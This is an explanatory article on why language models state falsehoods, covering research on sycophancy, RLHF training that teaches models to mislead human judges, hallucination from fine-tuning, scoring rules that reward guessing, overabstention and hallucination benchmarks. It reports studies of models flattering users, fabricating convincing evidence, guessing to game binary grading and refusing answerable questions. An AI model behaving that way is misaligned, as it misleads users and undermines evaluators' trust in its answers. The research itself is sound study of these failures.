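A rater may also like an answer because it agrees with what the user said. Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to endorse a user's view, even a mistaken one. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. An assistant that could correctly attribute John Donne's poem "Song" discussed it as Sylvia Plath's when the user said she wrote it.

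Those assistants are long out of date, but Sharma and colleagues also looked for a cause in the data Bai and colleagues had collected. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as often as a full reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers, which conflicts with favoring answers that match the user's beliefs only when the user is wrong.

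To study that conflict, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that agreed with them with answers that corrected them. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters, who had no internet access, also chose the correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had a model write them and kept the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so the percentages are not estimates of how often raters are fooled in ordinary work.

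Shapira and colleagues used less extreme answers. They took factual questions in which the user had a false belief and had a model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. They then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the correcting answers scored higher on the rest.

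Their theory predicts that training will increase agreement with the false belief on the first group of questions and reduce it on the second, at least when the training is light. They tested this by generating several answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement rose in the first group and fell in the second. Under stronger training, agreement can rise even where agreeing answers score lower on average, if a few of them score extremely high. The theory also implies that training will change little on questions where the starting model almost always corrects the user, because there are few agreeing answers to amplify.

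Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters who do not share a user's belief may still reward agreement with it because the agreeing answer seems more supportive. Other raters do share the belief, and the researchers conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. None of these studies tested the conjecture, but a developer could act on it cheaply by having someone other than the prompt's writer rate each conversation.

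Language models show some sycophancy before any training on human feedback. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five families, from base models to finished releases. They placed a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how far it moved the probabilities of the options. Every base model shifted towards the claimed answer, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger described as usually wrong. Post-training changed the size of these shifts but seldom their order, which matched between base and released models in 196 of 200 comparisons.

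Post-training, by contrast, made models more likely to give up a correct answer after an objection. The base models of three families could handle the test, in which the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." These base models gave up at most 20% of their correct answers at any level of certainty, except for the answers Qwen2.5's base model was least sure of. The post-trained models gave up more than their base models at every level, and the released ones gave up over half of the correct answers they were unsure of. When the user instead replied by naming a wrong option, post-trained models switched to it on 61–100% of questions, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question.

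This behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only on example answers gave way most often, and preference training reduced this. In OLMo 2, the problem grew at every stage. The models in the main experiments had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered with a single letter, without reasoning first, so the percentages may not hold for current chatbots. But the results do rule out the idea that raters introduce all the sycophancy.

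Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that research on sycophancy does not test whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. This gap is serious for studies of flattery but matters less for factual accuracy, because a researcher can see that an answer has changed from right to wrong without asking how people perceived it.

### Whether raters approve more wrong answers

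Feedback training may also make errors harder to detect, which would be more worrying. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks. In the first, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who could program had ten minutes to judge each program. They could consult the passage or run the code, and they did not know which outputs came from the model after training.

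Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The judges also accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward fitted to judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward fitted to general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

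The judges were as diligent after the model's training as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong choices. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

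Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but during training the software cut them to fewer than 500. In 86–88% of cases, what remained did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether it was true.

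They then repeated one of the two question-answering experiments with the full passages, a newer model and a prompt that told it to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the new model and prompt but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. This is consistent with an earlier check by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on actual correctness became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

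Chandna and colleagues replicated one of the three settings and did not repeat the human judging. They also report that the original team defended the missing information as a realistic part of the design. This defence has some merit, because a rater who is asked about Mia Holdner and has no obituary to check is in much the same position as a reward model without the passage. The original results are therefore best read as showing what RLHF can do when the reward cannot depend on the truth. They are weak evidence about RLHF when the raters and reward model have the relevant document.

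Commercial products have had related problems. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI said a model's behaviour had worsened because the company gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. Chandna and colleagues accept that such incentives have misled people in practice, but they distinguish users' clicks on what they like from paid annotators' judgements.

### Example answers that contain unfamiliar facts

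Accurate training examples can also lead to hallucinations. Suppose an expert writes an example answer that correctly gives Mia Holdner's birthday, but the date was not in the pretraining text. To predict the answer, the model has to memorise the date. If it trains on many examples like this, it may also learn to give a specific date when asked about people it has no information on.

Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They fine-tuned a model to answer questions from memory and varied how many of the examples contained facts it had not learned in pretraining. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than examples consistent with what it already knew. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly. They conclude that models get most of their facts from pretraining, while fine-tuning teaches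 them to use those facts more efficiently.

Later work suggests how the habit spreads. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar examples in its training data were answered, so it states a date if those examples did. Sun and colleagues found that learning a new fact makes a model more likely to use the words of that answer, even in unrelated contexts. After learning that Mia Holdner was born on April 1, for example, a model might become more likely to give that date as someone else's birthday.

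Whether an example is safe to train on therefore depends on what the model has already learned, as well as on the facts. A true sentence can be harmless for a model trained on the obituary but harmful for one that wasn't. Hiring better-informed writers may make the examples more accurate but increase hallucinations, because those writers may include more facts that the model hasn't learned.

### Errors that feedback reduces

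RLHF does not guarantee accuracy because it rewards whatever raters prefer. Whether it makes accuracy worse depends on the subject, the raters and the starting model, and some evidence shows that it improves accuracy. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF raised their large models' scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and that the gain grew with model size. Their two largest models also did better after RLHF on almost every standard test of language and knowledge. The exception was TriviaQA, which asks for facts from memory.

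This pattern fits a reward that depends on what raters judge to be true. Many raters can recognise a popular myth, and a large model has usually seen the correction in its training text, so feedback can make it choose the correction more often. A trivia question asks for a fact that the rater may not know and the model may never have learned, and feedback can't supply that missing fact.

Training on human feedback can increase or decrease even sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, two kinds increased. The researchers also instructed a model to be sycophantic and picked the best of 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the answers picked using Claude 2's reward model were still sycophantic, compared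 with about 25% using an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, so much of the remaining error came from the reward model.

Developers can replace some of the human raters with AI graders. Claude 2's reward model combined human judgements of helpfulness with AI judgements of harmlessness. Shapira and colleagues argue that using written rules and AI oversight could avoid passing on the raters' biases. But someone still has to look up the right date for the rubric an AI grader needs to grade an answer about an obscure birthday.

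Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman showed that a penalty on agreement can work. A program can detect that an answer agrees with the user, but the penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, so this correction also requires the developer to check what the user said.

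## How scoring right and wrong answers teaches guessing

Most tests of language models, like training with automatic grading, mark each answer right or wrong rather than relying on raters' preferences. This scoring can still encourage false statements because it usually gives "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer.

### Why guessing scores higher

Under binary grading, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. A model with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering is better whenever $p$ is above zero. A model that knows nothing about Mia Holdner can guess any date for her birthday and score 1/365 of a point on average.

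Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong scoring, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes about the possible answers. The number of possible responses is finite and at least one must be correct, so at least one has a positive chance of being correct and therefore a higher expected score than any abstention. The proof also applies to a model with a search tool, because guessing still raises its expected score when the search finds nothing.

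Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors. According to OpenAI's figures, as relayed in Particle News' *OpenAI says incentives drive AI hallucinations, calls for scoreboard overhaul*, o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and got 75% wrong, while the newer model abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. That leaves 24% right for o4-mini and 22% for the newer model.

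In 2025, Kalai and colleagues checked how ten prominent benchmarks treat abstentions. Eight came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The others were SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten grade answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem. "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly false answer.

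Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some of them rarely call for abstaining. IFEval, for instance, checks whether a text follows instructions such as avoiding commas. The wider HELM project also includes tests in which "I don't know" can be the right answer. But Kalai and colleagues chose these ten because they get so much attention from developers and on leaderboards.

### A penalty for wrong answers

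Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ points and an abstention still earns 0. The expected score for answering is then $p - (1-p)L$, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence threshold $t$, the test's designer sets $L = t/(1-t)$:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t$$

For a model that is 40% sure of its answer, the scores work out as follows:

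| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 | Abstain |

The 2025 version of Kalai and colleagues' paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but that penalty corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. The 2026 version has the correct penalty, 3.

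Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.75, a model scores best by answering only when it is more than 75% sure. Researchers trace this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have also used penalties for wrong answers.

A penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would put the GPT-5 model ahead of o4-mini on the rounded SimpleQA figures. With a penalty of 1, the two would score −4 and −51 per hundred questions. A program that always replied "I don't know" would score zero and beat both, so a good score under a penalty does not show that a model is useful.

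Kalai and colleagues add two proposals to the old rule. They want test designers to state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. They also want this done in established benchmarks instead of creating more specialised hallucination tests. A model that knows the penalty can guess when wrong answers carry none and abstain when it is high. If the question doesn't state the penalty, a cautious model may score lower than a reckless one only because its threshold for answering differs from the grader's.

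They tried this on SimpleQA with four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this method reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the penalty stated, it improved the scores of all four models at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, although at zero they used a different version in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

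The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the double-checking method, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Stating the penalty is of limited use if a model overestimates its chance of being right.

### When the score is a training reward

The same arithmetic applies when the score is a reward in reinforcement learning. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Training then makes the above-average responses more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

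Suppose a model gives eight responses to a question: one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions. Binary grading gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so the average reward is 1/8. The right answer is 7/8 above the average and the other seven responses are 1/8 below it, so training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a false answer. If wrong answers earn −1 instead, the average falls to −1/2, and training encourages the abstentions because their reward of 0 is now above average. But in a group with six right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average under this second scheme is 5/8, so training discourages abstaining.

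Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested this three-way reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared it with a binary reward on two small open models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the models on a question set called CRAG and tested them on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives averages over the four sets, as percentages of all questions:

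| Model and setting | Right, binary reward | Right, three-way reward | Wrong, binary reward | Wrong, three-way reward | Withheld, three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 36.7 | 31.0 | 63.3 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Llama, with documents | 52.2 | 44.4 | 47.7 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| Qwen, no documents | 28.6 | 18.6 | 70.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |
| Qwen, with documents | 47.9 | 37.6 | 50.1 | 14.6 | 47.8 |

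The models trained with the binary reward almost never abstained. The three-way reward removed roughly three to eight wrong answers for each right answer lost, but it left between a third and two-thirds of the questions unanswered. Whether that is better for the user depends on how much a wrong answer harms them.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $a$, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above $(1+a)/2$. Raising $a$ from 0 to 0.5 moves this threshold from 50% to 75%. On CRAG with documents, this change increased Llama's abstentions from 24.0% to 33.7% of questions. Wrong answers fell by 3.6 percentage points and right answers by 6.1. The higher threshold should remove more right answers than wrong ones, because the additional answers withheld are 50%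 to 75% likely to be right.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward of 0 gives the best balance. They measure balance as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The neutral reward scores answers the same way, so the comparison favours it. A hospital that considered a wrong answer three times as harmful as a right answer is helpful might reasonably prefer the higher setting.

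### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can instead have the model answer every question and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a reward that subtracts a Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $q$ is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. A model that is 40% likely to be right but states a confidence of 1 gets a reward of 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, for an average of −0.2. If it states 0.4, its average reward is 0.16. In general, a model that states its true probability $p$ gets an average reward of $p^2$, so the reward also favours the answer most likely to be right.

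Some penalties for misplaced confidence lack this property. If Damani and colleagues had used the logarithmic loss from pretraining, a model that was 40% likely to be right and reported 40% confidence would score about −0.27 on average. It could score 0 by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward that scored its stated confidence as well as its correctness. They used questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. The model's accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a model trained only on correctness, but the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 3 percentage points instead of 37. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty after answering, before it stated its confidence, reduced its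 gap only to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six other question sets, the gap was 40 points before training, 46 after training on correctness alone and 21 after training with the Brier term. The model also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

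With this method, the model withholds no answers, so a reader might receive a wrong birthday labelled "40% confident". The deployer can hide answers below a chosen confidence and change that cut-off without retraining the model.

### Models that stop answering

Training a model to abstain can make it abstain too often. R-Tuning, a method that Wei and colleagues compared with their own, trains a model on example answers, with "I don't know" as the answer to questions the model has repeatedly failed. Before this training, Llama got 83.0% of the problems right in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. After R-Tuning on CRAG, it got 2.4% right and abstained on 91.3%. The model trained with the three-way reward got 84.6% right and abstained on only 2.7%, so teaching a model to abstain does not have to make it abstain too often.

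Reinforcement learning can cause the same problem. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that when a model received no penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, it wrongly refused many more of them and its accuracy dropped sharply. Adding a penalty recovered much of the loss. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model that solved about 70% of its mathematics problems and rewarded it for saying "I don't know". The model kept answering whenever that earned more reward on average than abstaining. When abstaining earned sufficiently more, the model ended up attempting at most a fifth of new problems. An ideal test-taker would still have answered the problems it was nearly certain to solve.

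*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can make a model less likely to answer even the questions it could get right. Suppose that answering every question loses points on average, and that the model's decisions to answer different questions depend on shared internal settings. Training then lowers the model's tendency to answer any question. As answers become rare, the reward has less effect on that tendency, and so does the KL penalty, which should keep the model close to its starting point. The average reward rises towards zero throughout, so the training curve seems to show improvement.

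They also found a problem with the usual version of GRPO, which divides each reward's difference from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. If seven of eight responses are abstentions and one is wrong, the wrong response gets a score of about −2.6 whether the penalty was 1, 3 or 9. A right answer in its place would get about +2.6. When answers are this rare, training therefore favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, whatever threshold the developer intended.

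Their proof covers simplified models, but in experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve within the first ten training steps. This does not happen in every case. Qwen's answers to CRAG questions without documents were wrong more often than right before Wei and colleagues trained it, yet afterward it still answered about a third of them. Che and colleagues recommend training the model to report its confidence on every question and applying the threshold only in deployment. Their recommendation is close to Damani and colleagues' method.

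Other results are mixed. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining can reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compared training Qwen3-14B to abstain with training a separate program to decide which of the unchanged model's answers to show. The experiments made progress in selecting answers but did not establish reliable abstention across datasets.

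### Who sets the threshold?

A user may prefer an uncertain answer to no answer. Someone trying to remember a film title can check a guess in seconds, so even a 40% chance of being right is useful, but the same chance would be unacceptable for a drug dose. Kalai and colleagues contrast the harm of inventing an expansion for an acronym with that of misstating how many people a lift can carry. They consider it impractical to calculate the real harm of every error, and propose stating a confidence threshold even if it is somewhat arbitrary.

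Stating the penalty for a wrong answer works in a test, but people rarely do this when they ask an ordinary question. The deployer could state one in the model's standing instructions, since an airline knows better than the developer what quoting the wrong baggage fee would cost. The developer would still have to choose a default penalty for everyone else. OpenAI's published ranking puts a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify how far apart they are.

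Training with a fixed reward also fixes the threshold, the success rate above which answering earns more than abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) criticises Wei and colleagues' reward for setting it at 50% on every question. It proposes varying the reward for abstaining from +1, when all the model's attempts at a question fail, to −1, when they all succeed. The threshold stays at 50%, where answering and abstaining are both still worth 0, but the change pushes the model harder to abstain on hard questions and answer easy ones. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model give up partway through its reasoning for a fixed reward, which the developer can adjust to control how often the model gives up.

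Three categories of response are also a crude way to describe uncertainty. "Sometime in autumn" is a useful answer to a question about Adam Kalai's birthday, but a grader expecting an exact date may mark it wrong. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) argues that penalties ignore how a model divides its probability between wrong answers and "I don't know", and proposes a score based on the whole distribution. The categories can also be hard to apply. *The Scoring Problem in Multi-Model LLM Benchmarks* reports that measured hallucination rates for five models on TruthfulQA ranged from 8.9% to 31.3%, depending on how graders treated abstentions, policy refusals and unclear answers.

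### Do leaderboards shape training?

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers effectively optimise benchmark scores throughout their work, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. If so, changing how popular tests are scored would change the models. To support their claim about developers, they show that developers publish results on the same few tests. This is evidence that developers pay attention to those tests, but it does not measure how much a leaderboard affects training. GPT-5-mini is a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim, because OpenAI released it even though abstaining lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA.

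The evidence about training rewards is much stronger. Wei and colleagues changed the reward and found that abstention nearly disappeared under binary grading. Damani and colleagues found that a correctness-only reward worsened calibration on unfamiliar subjects. A developer who trains with such a reward will encourage guessing even if no leaderboard exists, so changing the benchmarks would help only if it led developers to change their rewards too.

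Researchers have adopted error penalties unevenly. Che and colleagues say the penalties are spreading in evaluations, and several research groups have used them in training rewards. Kalai and colleagues cite a recent "net score" that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and AA-Omniscience, which Anthropic runs on its models, counts abstentions separately from errors. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error, but its main score is still binary accuracy.

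Developers' own reports have changed less. In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the published documentation for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The documentation for all nine included results on dozens of benchmarks, but none of it included calibration, although OpenAI had reported it for GPT-4 in 2023.

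## How often current models state falsehoods

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% incorrectly. When the test launched in November 2025, the two most accurate models each got 39% right, and one of them got about 49% wrong. Models have become much more accurate in a year. The questions are deliberately hard and the models have to answer from memory, so these figures don't measure how often a chatbot gets everyday questions wrong.

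### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built the test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law was revised to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The team wanted questions that only an expert could answer. They also tried the questions on leading models and used the results to keep the set difficult.

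The model is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then compares the response with a reference answer. One question is about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the question counts as not attempted.

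In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy, dropped the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one. Some of the new questions are public too, so a developer could train on them. When version 1.1 launched, the average difference between 86 models' scores on the public and private questions was only 0.2 points, so there was no sign that they had memorised the public set.

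### Converting hallucination rates into errors

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page reports three main figures for each model. If a model gets $c$ of $N$ questions right and $i$ wrong, they are:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{N}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{N-c}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{N}$$

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions the model got right. It measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it did not give the right one, and the alternatives were to abstain or to give a partial answer. To find the error share, the proportion of all questions that the model got wrong, a reader can use either of two formulas:

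$$\frac{i}{N} = (1-\text{accuracy})\times\text{hallucination rate} = \text{accuracy} - \frac{\text{net score}}{100}$$

Claude Fable 5.2 had 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, was therefore about 12/21, or 57%. This rate can be misread as meaning that the model was wrong more often than right.

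A newsletter article, *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, wrongly describes the hallucination rate as wrong answers out of all answers. It reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which can't both be shares of the same total because they add up to 142%.

The table converts published results for six models. The first three come from Jackson and colleagues' paper and Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Those for Fable 5 and 5.1 come from a September review by Artificial Analysis (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the other figures, as are most of the net scores and Fable 5.2's hallucination rate. The last column excludes partial answers.

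| Model and test version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers marked right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), v1 | 39% | 81% | −10 | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, v1 | 16% | 26% | −6 | 22% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, v1 | 36% | 48% | 5 | 31% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5, v1 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 43 | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 43 | 24% | 26% |
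| Claude Fable 5.2, v1.1 | 79% | 57% | 67 | 12% | 13% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, less than a third of GPT-5's. It made fewer than half as many errors as GPT-5 because it declined most of the questions, but when it did answer, it was wrong slightly more often. Users therefore have no more reason to trust an answer from Haiku than one from GPT-5, at least on questions this hard.

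The hallucination rate can also exaggerate a change between two versions of a model. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, it rose by nine points, while the error share rose by less than two. Fable 5.1 attempted more questions and got more right, which shrank the rate's denominator. The extra right and wrong answers cancelled out, so the net score stayed the same. Claude Opus 5 changed in the same direction, with accuracy seven points higher than Opus 4.8's and a hallucination rate 14 points higher, at 50% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

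Artificial Analysis tested the Fable models with Anthropic's default fallback, which sends requests flagged for safety to another Claude model, so the scores reflect more than one model. In the September review of Fable 5.1, the fallback models produced about 4% of the output across all of Artificial Analysis's tests.

### Choosing between a bold model and a cautious one

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1 in early December, at about 4%. The error share can't exceed the hallucination rate, so each model was wrong on at most about 4% of all questions. A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The questions have changed since then, but hardly enough to explain the drop.

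A model can have a low error share because it leaves many questions unanswered. Suppose a cautious model with a 4% hallucination rate gets 48 of 100 questions right, gets two wrong and leaves the other 50 without a full answer. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is 46. Fable 5.1's September results work out to 67 right and 24 wrong, for a net score of 43. The two models would be close together on a leaderboard, but Fable 5.1 would make about twelve times as many errors.

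In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, but few users would weigh them equally. The bolder model is better for a user who will check every answer, while someone who will act on answers unchecked would do better with the cautious one. Fable 5.2 would give 31 more right answers per hundred questions than the hypothetical cautious model, but also 10 more wrong ones. It is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

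Choosing a model by hallucination rate alone can lead to a nearly useless one. On an older leaderboard for the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%. A model that small can't know many of the answers, so it must have declined to answer almost all the other questions. The net score can also favor models that decline to answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answered would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested.

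The best-scoring model also varied by subject. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health.

### Why other tests rank models differently

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is the well-known test most similar to AA-Omniscience. Researchers at Google took OpenAI's SimpleQA questions, removed duplicates, balanced the topics and corrected reference answers, leaving 1,000 questions. Models again answer from memory. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two percentages: right answers out of all questions, and right answers out of the questions attempted. For a model that attempts $A$ of $N$ questions and gets $c$ right, F1 equals $2c/(N+A)$.

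This formula penalizes guessing less than the net score does. The cautious model with 48 right and two wrong would have an F1 of 64, while a model with Fable 5.1's 67 right and 24 wrong would have about 70. For the same answers, the second model has a higher F1 but a lower net score than the cautious one.

Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmark, from December 2025, averages a model's scores on four tests, which cover recalling facts from memory, answering with web search, answering questions about images, and writing long answers that stay within a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro led at launch with an average of 68.8%, but its scores ranged from 46.1% on images to 83.8% with search, so the average is a poor guide to how the model will do on any one of these tasks.

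Vectara, a company that sells search software, tests only faithfulness, meaning whether an article supports a model's summary of it. A specially trained program judges each summary. In late 2025, Vectara switched to a set of more than 7,700 longer articles on subjects including law, medicine and finance. Gemini 3 Pro, which then led both AA-Omniscience and FACTS, produced unfaithful summaries 13.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a much smaller and cheaper model, did so 3.3% of the time.

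The two results are compatible, because a model can summarise an article without knowing anything else about the subject. Wide knowledge may even be a handicap, because a summary is unfaithful if the model adds details from memory, even true ones, such as the name of a chief executive whom the article doesn't name.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a long conversation with a professional. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, medical guidelines, research and coding, each with follow-up questions. The model has to cite a source for its factual claims, and a judging program looks for the sources online and checks whether they support the claims. For the best combination the researchers tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, about 30% of the claims checked were still hallucinated. The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is calculated differently, so the two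 can't be compared.

Later models have overtaken all of these scores, but the tests still measure different things. Artificial Analysis now also tests faithfulness in legal work, using a test built with the legal software company Harvey. For each of 120 private tasks, an AI agent reads the case documents and writes a memo, a deposition summary or some other document. One model flags statements that seem to contradict the case documents or have no basis in them, and a second model reviews each flagged statement and can dismiss the objection. A single serious error of this kind reduces the task's score to zero. The check does not cover citations to case law, so a memo could pass it and still cite a judgment that does not exist.

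### Errors in deployed assistants

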